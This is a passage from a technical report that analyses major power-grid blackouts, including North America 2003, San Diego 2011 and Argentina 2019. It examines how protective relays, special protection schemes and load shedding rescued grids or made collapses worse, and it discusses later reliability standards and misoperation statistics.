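| Northern Ohio | About 1,900 MW | Cleveland collapsed; most of Toledo was soon reconnected |
| Eastern Michigan | About 2,800 MW | Detroit collapsed |
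| New York | About 10,600 MW | New York City collapsed; much of the west of the state survived |
| Northern New Jersey | About 1,300 MW | Collapsed with New York City |
| Ontario | 7,800 MW | Most of the province collapsed |
| New England | About 1,100 MW | Most of the region survived |

The Cleveland area lost generation faster than relays disconnected load. Seven units producing 2,447 MW, half of it at the Perry nuclear station, tripped on low frequency within about two seconds, while the relays shed about 1,750 MW. The load shedding therefore failed to keep the city's power on. Toledo recovered mainly because lines reconnected automatically, including East Lima–Fostoria Central, whose trip had sent the first large swing of power around Lake Erie.

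Relays in eastern New York State shed 7,115 MW of load, and the utility that serves New York City dropped more than 40% of its load, but the frequency kept falling because more generators were tripping. The Task Force thought that the area could have balanced itself if it had separated more slowly and more generation had been running, but that the swings were too fast and too large. The relays also removed less load than their settings implied because voltages were changing.

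Ontario shed 3,000 MW of load and then another 4,800 MW. But lines inside the province had opened, leaving hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River, which produced 2,300 MW, connected to New York. About 2,500 MW was also still flowing out to Michigan and Ohio. Together, these two losses roughly offset the second round of load shedding. The frequency fell to 56 Hz before the links to Michigan opened at 16:11:57, and the province's grid collapsed one second later.

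Those same hydroelectric stations helped save western New York. Their output and the load shedding there more than made up the shortage, and the frequency rose to 63.4 Hz, high enough to trip several nuclear units. The island kept supplying about 5,700 MW of customer load, and operators later used it to restart the grid in New York and Ontario. The rescue was partly luck, since no scheme had been designed to bring the Ontario stations into the island.

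The relays' contribution in New England is harder to judge. The region had been exporting almost 600 MW to New York, so it had a surplus when the links opened. The Task Force credited New England's survival to sufficient generation and fast load shedding. In Canada's Maritime provinces, which stayed connected to New England, a special protection scheme disconnected 380 MW of generators. The scheme was meant to act if a line to New England was lost, but the surge triggered it while that line was still in service.

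New England had lost so much load that its voltage rose too high, and relays switched off capacitors, which supply reactive power. Industrial customers then reconnected automatically, the voltage fell, and parts of the region came close to voltage collapse. By 16:40 operators had disconnected 505 MW by hand, which helped stabilise the island.

The investigators had not finished simulating these last stages when they reported. NERC had modeled events up to 16:11:00, before Ontario collapsed, and both reports describe the explanations for later events as the best available hypotheses.

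### New limits on relay settings

In February 2004, before either report was complete, NERC told transmission owners to review the zone 3 relays on all lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The Task Force wanted the review to include important 115- and 138-kilovolt lines, and zone 2 relays that reached as far as zone 3 relays. In Michigan, Consumers Power had already reduced the limit on the zone 2 relays for the Argenta lines from 88 ohms to 55, so the lines could carry 60% more current at the same voltage and angle before a relay would open them.

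The NERC board did not approve a permanent standard until February 2008, and the federal regulator followed in March 2010, according to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*. Under the NERC standard's main criterion, a relay must not trip a line carrying up to 150% of the highest load it is rated to carry for about four hours in any season. Owners must check this at 85% of normal voltage with a substantial flow of reactive power. The standard has twelve alternative criteria for particular circumstances.

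If the line in the worked example has a rating of 2,000 amperes, the owner has to assume 3,000 amperes at 170 kV, which gives a reading of 57 ohms. The zone 3 limit of 80 ohms would have to be lowered to less than 57 ohms, and the heavy load that produced a reading of 75 ohms would no longer open the line.

By the same arithmetic, Sammis–Star in 2003, at 130% of its rating and about 91% of normal voltage, would have produced a reading about 23% above the highest at which the standard lets a relay trip. A compliant relay would very probably have kept the line in service, unless the unusually high reactive flow had shifted the reading's angle too far. On the East Lima line, where the voltage was 80% of normal, a compliant relay would have tolerated about 141% of the line's rating.

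The standard covers steady overloads but not the power swings that opened the lines between Pennsylvania and New York, so FERC ordered NERC to write another standard on swings. NERC required regional councils to study under-voltage load shedding, but installing it remained optional.

Later events give little direct evidence that the new settings work. North America had no other blackout on the scale of 2003 in the years up to the Texas emergency of 2021, but such blackouts are rare enough that this could be chance, and operators also received better training and tools. The Texas emergency did not test the settings because overloaded lines were not the threat to the grid. The same kind of trip began both Indian blackouts of July 2012, which confirms that the danger is real, but the American standard does not apply in India, so those blackouts cannot show how well the new settings work. Better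 evidence would be a disturbance in which North American lines ran far above their ratings at low voltage and stayed in service until operators relieved them.

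## American Southwest 2011 and Argentina 2019: special schemes that met conditions they were not set for

The distance relays that spread the 2003 blackout each protected a single line, whereas a special protection scheme serves a whole region. On 8 September 2011, two such schemes operated as designed in southern California, and San Diego lost all its power. On 16 June 2019, a scheme in Argentina that should have disconnected some generators sent no signal, and the national grid collapsed within half a minute. In both cases, engineers had not set up the schemes for the state the network was in.

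### Eleven minutes in the Southwest

In 2011 power reached the San Diego area by three parallel routes. One was a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona, and another was five 230-kilovolt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear power station. The third ran between them through the weaker networks of a federal power agency and a local utility, the Imperial Irrigation District (IID). FERC and NERC (2012) jointly investigated the 2011 blackout and found that about 2.7 million customers lost power in California, Arizona and the Mexican region of Baja California.

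The 2011 blackout began when a technician was isolating a capacitor bank on the Arizona line. He wrote the time of one step beside a later step on his list and so skipped two steps, one of which would have diverted the current. He then opened a switch that was still carrying load, and the arc grew until it connected two of the line's three phases. Relays correctly opened the line within 43 milliseconds. The line had been carrying 1,391 MW, 77% of its limit, and had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade.

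Most of the power moved to the San Onofre lines. The table shows the total current on those five lines, because a scheme at San Onofre would disconnect them all if the total stayed above 8,000 amperes.

| Time | Event | Current on the San Onofre lines |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Arizona line trips | 5,900 A |
| 15:27:49 | A gas turbine in Baja California trips | 6,200 A |
| 15:28:16 | Two overloaded IID transformers in the Coachella Valley trip | 6,600 A |
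| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips; 444 MW of customers lose supply | Up to 7,800 A, then about 7,200 A |
| 15:35:40–15:37:42 | Transformers around Yuma and Pilot Knob trip | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A zone 3 relay opens the line from El Centro to Pilot Knob | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme disconnects 432 MW of generation | 9,500 A |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 A |
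| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts San Diego off | None |

IID had set the relays on the Coachella Valley transformers to trip at 127% of the normal rating. The loss of the Arizona line pushed their load to 130%, and both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. They would have stayed in service at 150%, the level in NERC's relay standard that the inquiry recommended as a guideline. IID had meant to set the Ramon transformer's relay at 120% but set it at 207% by mistake. The higher setting kept that transformer running for about four minutes longer, but IID's plan for saving it relied on gas turbines that took ten minutes to start.

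None of the neighbouring operators knew how much these transformers mattered. The transformers' low-voltage side ran at 92 kilovolts, and planners generally left equipment below 100 kilovolts out of their studies of the main grid. IID's own software had shown 44 minutes earlier that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would push the other past its trip point, but the operator was not watching that display.

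### The scheme on the S Line

The S Line is a 230-kilovolt line that connects IID's grid to San Diego's. Its scheme originally protected the only transformer that took power from the line at IID's El Centro substation. IID later installed a second transformer there, which gave the power another path, and the scheme then served to protect a transformer further inside the substation. The scheme disconnected generators in Baja California if more than 269 MW flowed into IID, and opened the line if the flow exceeded 289 MW.

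On 8 September 2011, the transformer that the scheme protected was at 38% of its normal rating. The transformer's own overload relay would have tripped at 178%, so it could have carried more than four times as much power before that happened. The scheme measured the flow on the line, not the load on the transformer.

Disconnecting generators can relieve a line that carries some of their power elsewhere. But after the El Centro–Pilot Knob line tripped, the S Line was the only link to southern IID. Its flow depended on how much power IID's customers needed, so removing generators at the other end could not reduce it. The replacement power came down the San Onofre lines, raising their current by 1,100 amperes. Four seconds later, with the S Line's flow still too high, the scheme opened it.

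FERC and NERC simulated the alternatives:

| Action by the S Line scheme | Current on the San Onofre lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the generators, then opens the line (what happened) | 8,700 A | San Diego separates and collapses |
| Opens the line only | 7,730 A | IID collapses; San Diego and Yuma probably survive |
| Disconnects the generators only | Above 8,000 A | San Diego separates |
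| Does nothing | Above 8,000 A | San Diego separates |

San Diego would therefore have separated even if the scheme had not acted. Opening the line would probably have saved San Diego, but the scheme had already disconnected 432 MW of generation that San Diego needed, which cancelled the benefit. That loss also left San Diego with less generation of its own after the separation.

IID had supplied the scheme's settings without studying how they would work with its own transformer protection. San Diego Gas & Electric, which implemented them, had checked them only against its own relays.

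In those seconds, a third scheme disconnected a 128 MW turbine near Blythe because the El Centro–Pilot Knob trip had removed an opposing flow from a line the scheme protected. This did not affect the San Onofre lines, but this scheme, too, was responding to a change its designers had probably not considered.

### The separation scheme at San Onofre

Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, classed it as a "safety net". Such schemes are for rare, severe disturbances outside normal planning, and they sacrifice part of the grid to limit a collapse. The San Onofre scheme was designed to cut San Diego off from Edison's network and leave the two nuclear units connected to the north. Its relay had a longer delay for a small excess of current than for a large one, and on 8 September the delay was 26 seconds.

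The scheme had never operated before, and no one, including Edison, had studied what would happen if it did. CAISO, the state's grid operator, had alarms for the official limit of 2,500 MW on the San Onofre lines and thought it had 30 minutes to bring the flow back below that limit. It could not monitor the scheme's trigger of about 3,100 MW, and began calling on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start.

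Disconnecting customers would have been quicker. San Diego Gas & Electric estimated that it could have shed about 240 MW within two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. At the ratio of power to current recorded just after the Arizona line tripped, 240 MW is about 600 amperes. Shedding that much would have reduced the final current from 8,700 amperes to about 8,100, still slightly too high. If operators had started when the Ramon transformer tripped, they would have had nearly six minutes, probably enough to shed a second block.

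When the San Onofre scheme operated, San Diego had already lost its route from Arizona, and the San Onofre lines were carrying all of its imports. The inquiry's simulation found that without the scheme's operation, San Diego, Baja California and Yuma would have kept their supply, and the effects elsewhere would have been limited. The simulation closely matched the measured flow on the San Onofre lines, so there is good evidence that the scheme made the blackout much worse.

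The scheme did not protect the nuclear station either. When the lines opened, the station's turbines sped up briefly, and their controls shut both units down about six seconds later. The shutdown happened to help the rest of the western grid, which had just lost 3,400 MW of demand. Losing the station's 2,300 MW cut the resulting surplus to 1,100 MW.

### Load shedding in the San Diego island

The area that separated had been using roughly 6,800 MW and had lost about half of its supply. Its frequency fell from 60 Hz to about 57.4 Hz in some 0.7 seconds, an average of 3.7 Hz per second. Even so, under-frequency relays disconnected more load than the imports that had been lost:

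| Area | Load shed by relays |
|---|---|
| San Diego | 3,080 MW |
| Baja California | 512 MW |
| Yuma | 209 MW |
| Total | 3,801 MW |

If all the generators had stayed connected, this load shedding would have covered the 3,400 MW shortage with about 400 MW to spare. But about 590 MW of generation in Baja California tripped within roughly a second, which was more than the load the relays there had shed. This left a shortage of about 200 MW. By the 2% rule from the earlier sections, a fall of nearly 3 Hz would have cut the remaining demand by about 170 MW. This fits the recordings, which show the frequency pausing at about 57.2 Hz.

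Three San Diego generators had protection set to trip them at 57.3 Hz, just above that level. They and a smaller unit tripped, removing another 570 MW. The frequency then fell below 57 Hz, and most of the remaining generators tripped. By 15:38:38, 17 seconds after the separation, the whole area had lost power.

The load shedding was therefore large enough to rescue the area but failed because generators tripped first. This calculation ignores voltage, which may have mattered when so much load disconnected within a second. FERC and NERC thought that the Mexican utility, CFE, might benefit from checking whether its load-shedding and generator settings worked together. CFE had designed its plan for a larger island covering the southern part of the western grid.

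### Argentina's scheme for disconnecting generators

Argentina's large hydroelectric stations in the north-east are far from Buenos Aires. If a main line between the stations and the city trips, the stations may produce more power than the remaining lines can carry. Their rotors then speed up and can lose synchronism with the rest of the grid. For more than 40 years, Argentine transmission companies have prevented this with special protection schemes that immediately disconnect some of the generators. The grid loses their power but stays connected to the other generators.

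Gustavo Lopetegui, Argentina's energy secretary, explained the 2019 blackout to a Senate committee 17 days after it happened, presenting preliminary findings from the grid operator CAMMESA, the transmission company Transener, and the National University of La Plata. The hearing's transcript, Senado de la Nación's *Reunión de la Comisión de Minería, Energía y Combustibles* (2019), describes two parallel 500-kilovolt lines that ran south from the Colonia Elía substation, one to Campana and one to Belgrano. On 18 April Transener took the Campana line out of service to move a tower that the river had nearly reached. It also built a bypass so that the Belgrano line could supply Campana.

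The bypass was a reasonable way to keep Campana supplied, but it changed the layout on which the scheme relied. This simplified example, in which only the 1,200 MW is a real figure, shows the kind of rule involved:

| Line to Campana | Line to Belgrano | Generation to disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Trips | None |
| Out of service | Trips | 1,200 MW |

If one line trips while both are in service, the other can carry much of the power, but if only one is in service and it trips, the scheme has to act. According to Lopetegui, the program was still set for two lines because Transener had not reprogrammed it after building the bypass. Transener admitted the omission, and Lopetegui said the company had judged reprogramming unnecessary.

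At 07:06:24 on Sunday 16 June 2019 a short circuit, one of about 60 a year on Argentina's 500-kilovolt network, disconnected the Belgrano line, which was carrying 1,650 MW. The automatic scheme should have signalled the Yacyretá and Salto Grande stations to cut their output by 1,200 MW, about 9% of national demand, but it never did. Within two seconds the stations had lost synchronism with the rest of the grid, and relays opened two more lines. This separated the north-east and Uruguay from the rest of Argentina, which lost 3,200 MW of supply instead of 1,200.

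The hearing slides, *Acerca del evento eléctrico del 16 de junio* (Lopetegui, 2019), quote the La Plata engineers' finding that flows through this corridor were within its limits. Some critics had blamed the blackout on excessive imports from Brazil through it. The line had been running close to its limit for weeks, however, and a limit that relies on such a scheme is safe only if the scheme works. After the blackout, operators treated the scheme as unavailable until the Campana line returned in early July.

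### Why the rest of Argentina collapsed too

The separation alone should not have blacked out the whole country. Argentine rules require distribution companies and large users to have relays ready to shed at least 50% of demand, enough for a sudden loss of about 40% of supply. Lopetegui said proper load shedding would have cut off about 40% of demand. Restoring supply would have taken less than the 14 hours it took.

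Five of Argentina's 105 larger generating units, including the Embalse nuclear station, tripped before the frequency fell to the level at which their owners had agreed to disconnect. This raised the loss by 1,500 MW to 4,700 MW, or 38% of generation. In addition, 69 of the 74 distribution companies shed less load than they should have, leaving the total shed 1,500 MW too low.

The outcome seems to have been close, judging by the figures in Lopetegui's slides. If the 4,700 MW of lost generation was 38% of the total, the total was about 12,400 MW, and the relays should have been able to shed 6,200 MW of load. They shed about 1,500 MW less than that, which almost exactly matched the lost generation. That could have stopped the fall in frequency but would have left little to bring it back up. Lopetegui told the Senate that the frequency dropped to about 48.2 Hz and did not recover. After about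 20 seconds, the remaining generators disconnected to protect themselves.

By this arithmetic, fixing either failure would probably have prevented the national blackout, because each accounted for 1,500 MW. The La Plata engineers claimed more cautiously that avoiding both would have prevented the collapse. The order of events is uncertain. The slides put the early generator trips just after the load shedding, whereas Lopetegui told senators that they happened as the frequency was falling. His spoken account is more plausible, because 4,700 MW of shedding would have more than offset the first loss of 3,200 MW.

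Low demand made the fault more dangerous. The 3,200 MW was 24% of the 13,200 MW that customers were using that Sunday morning, but would have been only 14% of the demand of about 23,000 MW at the peak of a working day later that month.

The national regulator, ENRE, working with engineers from the University of Buenos Aires, later found that Transener's operating errors had led the system to collapse, according to El Heraldo's *Apagón masivo*. Runrún Eléctrico's *ENRE devuelve a CALF $ 645 mil por su accionar en el apagón del 2019* (2021) reported that Transener was fined 31.9 million pesos and that five distributors were fined 55.4 million in total for their own failures. CALF, a cooperative in Neuquén, received a payment because its protection had been in good order. Such payments reward companies whose relays work and address the incentive problem that India had in 2012, but a company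 that neglects its relays is fined only after a large disturbance has exposed the neglect.

### Listed events and unlisted states

The Southwest schemes acted when they should not have, while Argentina's failed to act when needed. In both cases the equipment followed its settings, but those settings were based on assumptions that no longer matched conditions.

| Scheme | What it responded to | Assumption behind it | Actual conditions |
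|---|---|---|---|
| S Line | Flow into IID | High flow threatens a transformer, and fewer generators mean less flow | Transformer at 38% of its rating; flow set by IID's demand |
| San Onofre | Current on five lines | Cutting San Diego off limits the damage | San Diego relied on those lines for half its supply |
| North-eastern Argentina | Loss of a listed line | Two lines run south from Colonia Elía | One line and a bypass |

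The Portland scheme, which separated South Australia in 2018, had the same weakness. None of the four schemes could check whether the rest of the network resembled the cases its designers had studied, and designers cannot study every case. If ten lines can each be in or out of service, there are 1,024 possible configurations, before any variation in demand or generation.

Operators in the western United States relied on a policy to "operate only in conditions that have been studied", in the words of WECC, the regional reliability body. But the studies in use on 8 September 2011 left out the 92-kilovolt network, which carried about 12% of the Arizona line's power after the line tripped. The main lines were at 59% and 78% of their official limits, so nothing on the operators' screens suggested that the grid was in an unstudied state. FERC and NERC concluded that those limits were invalid.

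Some mismatches would have been easy to detect. The S Line scheme could have measured the load on the transformer it was protecting. In Argentina, comparing the program's list of lines with measured flows would have shown no current on the Campana line for two months. The mismatch at San Onofre would have been harder to detect, because the scheme's designers would have needed to know whether the separated area could survive. India's planned islands required the same calculation, and the result changes during the day.

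### How reviews of these schemes changed

Before 2011, WECC's guideline required a review of a safety net if its unintended operation would cause a cascade or violate other performance standards. The rule was circular, because nobody can know whether a scheme would cause a cascade without studying it.

FERC and NERC recommended that owners periodically study all such schemes, including safety nets, and how they interact with other protection. They told IID and its partners to revisit the S Line scheme's purpose and settings, and Edison to coordinate its scheme with the nuclear station's controls and with load shedding. According to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, the FERC and NERC report made 27 recommendations, and NERC's president later raised eight broader concerns.

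NERC's standard on remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, later made periodic review compulsory, taking effect in 2021. Planners must evaluate each scheme at least once every five years, including whether it still serves its purpose and whether it interacts badly with other schemes. New or functionally modified schemes need a review before they enter service, and owners must analyse every operation and failure to operate.

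Such an evaluation should have revealed the problems with both Californian schemes. A study of the S Line would have shown how lightly loaded its transformer was, and a study of San Onofre would have shown how much power San Diego stood to lose. But the results depend on the model used. FERC and NERC found that the impedance values for the Coachella Valley transformers in WECC's planning and real-time models differed by a factor of two, which changed the transformers' calculated load by about 16%.

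The immediate changes in Argentina were narrower. Generators had to correct their protection settings, and distributors had to correct their load shedding. The government also proposed continuous monitoring of the feeders that distributors are supposed to disconnect. Lopetegui argued that no state could check every operation inside a transmission company. El Heraldo's *A un año del apagón masivo que dejó a toda la Argentina sin luz* (2020) quoted a critic who blamed the regulator for its lack of oversight before the blackout and for not auditing the transmission system afterwards.

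A review every five years would probably have missed the Argentine fault, because the bypass had existed for only 59 days. The American requirement to review a scheme before it enters service would not have helped either, because it applies when an owner modifies a scheme, and Transener had left its scheme unchanged. Catching the fault would have required a rule against changing the network before checking every scheme that depends on the old layout.

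## What separates the rescues from the failures

The table sorts the automatic actions in twelve emergencies between 2003 and 2025 by their effect compared with doing nothing. "Power balance" means arithmetic on the recorded losses, and "simulation" means that investigators reran the event on a computer model. The last column shows whether operators had time to act before the device did.

| Effect | Event | Automatic action | What it measured | Evidence | Time for operators |
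|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Western Europe 2006 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance | No |
| Very probable rescue | Spain and Portugal 2021 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance | No |
| Probable rescue | North-eastern Europe 2006 | Wind farms disconnect | Frequency | Power balance | No |
| Probable rescue | Western New York, New England 2003 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance | No |
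| Probable rescue | Southern India 2012 | Load shedding | Frequency | Rough power balance | No |
| Small rescues | Narora, Kolkata 2012 | Islanding | Frequency, where known | Survival recorded, design mostly not | No |
| Possible rescue | Victoria, New South Wales 2018 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance | No |
| Uncertain | Great Britain 2019 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance with 550 MW unexplained | No |
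| Barely operated | Texas 2021 | Load shedding | Frequency | Operators' orders | Yes |
| Failure to rescue | Cleveland, Detroit, New York City, Ontario 2003 | Load shedding | Frequency | Recordings | No |
| Failure to rescue | San Diego 2011 | S Line scheme | Flow on one line | Simulation | No |
| Failure to rescue | San Diego 2011 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance | No |
| Failure to rescue | Northern India 2012 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance | No |
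| Failure to rescue | South Australia 2016 | Load shedding | Frequency | Simulation | No |
| Failure to rescue | Argentina 2019 | Generator scheme, never acted | State of listed lines | Official findings | No |
| Failure to rescue | Argentina 2019 | Load shedding | Frequency | Power balance | No |
| Failure to rescue | Mumbai 2020 | Islanding | Not recorded | Regulator's order | Hours |
| Failure to rescue | Spain and Portugal 2025 | Load shedding | Frequency | Reconstruction | No |
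| Worsening | North America 2003 | Distance relays open healthy lines | Voltage and current | Simulation | 24 minutes |
| Worsening | Western Europe 2006 | Small plants disconnect | Frequency | Power balance | No |
| Worsening | San Diego 2011 | San Onofre scheme | Current on five lines | Simulation | 11 minutes |
| Probable worsening | Northern India 2012 | Distance relay opens last western circuit | Voltage and current | Order of trips | Not established |
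| Worsening | South Australia 2016 | Wind turbines stop | Number of voltage dips | Simulation | No |
| Probable worsening | Victoria, New South Wales 2018 | Portland scheme | Flows and frequency | Order of trips | No |
| Worsening | Great Britain 2019 | Embedded generators disconnect | Vector shift, rate of change of frequency | Power balance | No |
| Probable worsening | Spain and Portugal 2021 | Overload relay opens a line | Current | Order of trips | One minute |
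| Worsening | Spain and Portugal 2025 | Wind and solar plants disconnect | Voltage | Reconstruction | Under a minute |

### What the device measures

Frequency triggered every rescue for which the trigger is known. Any relay can measure it locally, without a communication link. The rest of the table does not support the idea that simple local measurements make an automatic action safe, because most of the load shedding that failed also responded to frequency, and most of the actions that made matters worse also used local measurements.

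Frequency's second and more important advantage is that it reflects the power balance of the whole connected grid, which load shedding is meant to correct. By contrast, voltage and current at one end of a line show the distance to a short circuit only if there is one. Adding measurements does not necessarily help, since the Portland scheme combined three and still mistook one event for another.

### Which way the action pushes

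In all nine cases where automatic action made things worse, the device disconnected something that the strained area was short of. Devices disconnected generation in Europe in 2006, South Australia in 2016 and Great Britain in 2019, and a line bringing in power or support in five other cases. In Spain in 2025, the plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power when the grid had too much of it.

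This pattern is partly true by definition, because removing what a grid lacks will usually harm it. It still helps engineers assess a device before an emergency, by considering what the grid is likely to be short of when the device operates. When load shedding operates, the grid is nearly always short of generation, so disconnecting customers reduces the shortage. When a relay that measures current on one line operates, what the grid lacks depends on the rest of the network.

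The effect of an automatic action depends on the situation. When wind farms disconnected in 2006, it helped the grid in the north-east but harmed it in the west. Opening a line can help one area while harming another, as in 2016, when relays protected Victoria by cutting off South Australia, which then collapsed.

Load shedding can deepen a power shortage if it disconnects a feeder whose solar panels produce more than its customers use, and it can raise a voltage that is already too high.

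### How fast the frequency falls and how much supply is lost

An automatic action in the right direction is not enough if it is too small or too late. The next table compares seven cases of load shedding. Its figures for supply lost include generators that disconnected during the event, and its figures for load shed include pumps.

| Event | Supply lost, as share of demand | Load shed, as share of supply lost | Rate of fall | Result |
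|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, New South Wales 2018 | 9% | 96% | 0.12 Hz per second | Held |
| Western Europe 2006 | 10% | 84% | 0.12–0.15 Hz per second | Held |
| Northern India, 30 July 2012 | 11–15% | Practically none | About 0.4 Hz per second | Collapsed |
| Spain and Portugal 2021 | 18% | 113% | 0.5–0.6 Hz per second | Held |
| Argentina 2019 | 36% | About 100% | Not recorded | Collapsed |
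| South Australia 2016 | 49% | Mostly too late | About 6 Hz per second | Collapsed |
| San Diego 2011 | 67% | 83% | 3.7 Hz per second | Collapsed |

The speed of the frequency drop alone is a poor guide to which grids were saved. Frequency fell more slowly in northern India than in Spain and Portugal in 2021, but the Indian relays shed almost no load. South Australia is the only case where frequency clearly fell too fast for the breakers.

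The size of the loss separates the rescues from the failures better. Where the relays worked, load shedding saved the grid when the loss was under a fifth of demand and failed when it was over a third. But South Australia's earlier separations probably break this rule. The state lost 825 to 950 MW in 1999, 2004 and 2005, and load shedding saved the grid each time. Even if demand on those days had been twice the 2016 figure, the loss would have been about a quarter of demand. The state had far more inertia at the time, which gave the relays time to act.

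The San Diego and Argentine grids collapsed for another reason. In both places, relays shed more load than the supply initially lost, but generators then disconnected at frequencies they should have survived, or that the load-shedding plan assumed they would survive. Even when relays disconnect enough customers, load shedding can fail if the generators' own protection disconnects them before the frequency recovers.

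Relays have a better chance of preventing a blackout when other equipment responds faster. Texas RE, the state's reliability monitor, credited batteries in its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) with stopping the fall in frequency sooner, and at a higher level, when a generating unit trips.

### Settings, coordination and time

Outdated or unsuitable settings explain most of the failures of special protection schemes, but they are a weaker explanation for how well load shedding works. In 2006 several countries shed much less load than they had planned, and the western grid still recovered.

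Load-shedding relays tolerate such errors because they keep measuring and act again if the frequency keeps falling. The S Line scheme carried out its planned action whether or not that action was reducing the flow, and Argentina's scheme could not correct for its missing signal. But repeated measurement helps only if there is time between steps, which South Australia lacked in 2016, and if the device measures what is going wrong. In Spain in 2025, the relays measured frequency while generators were disconnecting because of the voltage.

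It is fairer to judge a setting by whether a check before the blackout would have found the problem, because it is easy to call a setting unsuitable afterward. A check would have found the problem in Argentina but not in South Australia, where the owners' models left out the limit on voltage dips.

Poor coordination between companies contributed to several failures. In San Diego the generators' trip settings did not fit the load-shedding plan, and in India the state utilities had little reason to keep their relays ready. Coordination also failed within single companies. In Argentina Transener operated both the line and the scheme, and the Imperial Irrigation District supplied settings for the S Line without checking them against its own transformers.

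Extra time did not help operators who lacked information. The Ohio operators had 24 minutes but did not know the state of their grid, and the California operators had 11 minutes but could not see the San Onofre scheme's trigger. In Mumbai, several companies knew for hours that the city was in danger. The Texas operators had a clear frequency reading and the authority to disconnect customers, and they used both.

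### How often relays make mistakes

North American companies report each operation of their protection systems. A misoperation is a failure to act, a late action or an unnecessary one. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst, defines the misoperation rate as misoperations divided by all operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counted 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations during 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020.

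Misoperation rates vary by region. Texas RE reported 6.0% for 2025, up from 4.6% in 2024. In the western states, WECC counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports nearly 6% for the Midwest in 2024.

People cause many of these errors. Incorrect settings accounted for 26% of the 2024 total, and NERC attributed 43% to human performance when it also counted design errors, logic errors and mistakes staff left in equipment they had worked on.

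Unnecessary trips make up a substantial majority of reported misoperations, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the US. Kjølle, Aabø and Hjartsjø (2002) found the same in ten years of Norwegian records, in *Fault Statistics as a Basis for Designing Cost-Effective Protection and Control Solutions*. A misoperation rate of 5.6% therefore does not mean that a relay ignores one fault in eighteen.

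This is partly a result of duplication. Suppose a relay misses 1% of faults and trips needlessly 2% of the time. If two independent relays are installed and either can open the breaker, both miss the same fault only 0.01% of the time, but at least one trips needlessly about 4% of the time. If both have to agree, they miss about 2% of faults and trip needlessly 0.04% of the time. Letting either relay open the breaker is sensible on an ordinary day, when a needless trip does little harm because the grid can withstand the loss of one line, but on a strained grid the same trip can start a cascade.

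Hidden failures are defects that show up only under strain. A faulty part in a relay, for example, may have no effect until a nearby fault or overload exposes it, and the relay then trips a second line just after the first. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* cited a study in which relays were involved in 75% of the major disturbances that NERC recorded between 1984 and 1988. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021) argued in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States* that such defects greatly raise the likelihood of cascades.

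Recent figures are lower but still high. NERC found misoperations in 34 of 60 transmission-related events in 2024 (57%) and in 46 of 70 in 2023 (66%). These shares are hard to interpret because an event can involve many relay operations. If each has a 5.6% chance of being wrong, an event with 15 operations has a 58% chance of including at least one error, even if no error made the event worse. An extra trip may also have made the event large enough to report.

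NERC's *M-9 Protection System Misoperations* makes the stronger claim that misoperations helped spread nearly all major failures not caused by severe weather. But some of the worst actions in the table would probably not count as misoperations, because the relays followed their settings.

### How often special protection schemes work

There is much less evidence about special protection schemes. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the standard under which American owners identify relay errors, excludes them, so an error rate compiled from reports under that standard does not cover them. According to Texas RE, a Texas procedure requires separate reports on remedial action schemes and load shedding.

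Committees of IEEE, the engineering society, and CIGRE, an international association for large power systems, have surveyed the performance and reliability of these schemes around the world (Vaiman, 2013). Such surveys rely on owners to count the times a scheme acted, failed to act or acted needlessly. An owner can easily miss a failure to act if the grid survives anyway.

Selecting cases from disturbances does not solve this problem. CIGRE's *Report on survey to establish protection performance during major disturbances* covered events since 1986 in which the load lost exceeded one system-minute or the generation lost exceeded 10% of peak demand. One system-minute is the energy a grid delivers in one minute at peak demand, or 1,000 megawatt-hours for a grid with a 60,000 MW peak. If a scheme kept both losses within these limits, the survey would not include the event.

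Eight special protection schemes acted, or should have acted, in the twelve emergencies. Only Tasmania's in 2018 clearly did what the grid needed. The others were the S Line, San Onofre and Blythe schemes in 2011, the Portland scheme in 2018, the Argentine scheme in 2019, one in Canada's Maritime provinces in 2003 and one in Tunisia in 2006. One success in eight would be alarming if these schemes were a fair sample.

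### Plants and data centres that disconnect themselves

Generators that disconnected themselves accounted for 53% of the supply lost in western Europe in 2006 and 61% in Spain and Portugal in 2021. One new American standard requires wind farms, solar plants and batteries to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances instead of disconnecting, and another requires their owners to investigate unexpected drops in output. Both were due to take effect on 1 October 2026 (Hargrave, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*). The industry rejected three drafts of the ride-through standard before approving a fourth with 78% of the vote.

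Data centres now behave in a similar way. In January 2025 NERC published a review of an event in Virginia that began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Relays cleared the fault within a few hundredths of a second, but the line's automatic reclosing produced six voltage dips. The data centres' equipment counted the dips, as the South Australian wind turbines had done in 2016. It switched to batteries on the first dip and to the site's own generators on the third, and stayed on the generators until staff reconnected it by hand. Texas RE put the data-centre load lost at about 1,500 MW, while Hargrave gave 1,151 MW at about 60 data centres.

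The grid's frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz. Utility Dive (2026) reported that a transmission fault in the eastern United States led data centres to drop 1,800 MW in February 2025, and that another event that month removed 428 MW. The American Public Power Association (2026) counted two drops above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW.

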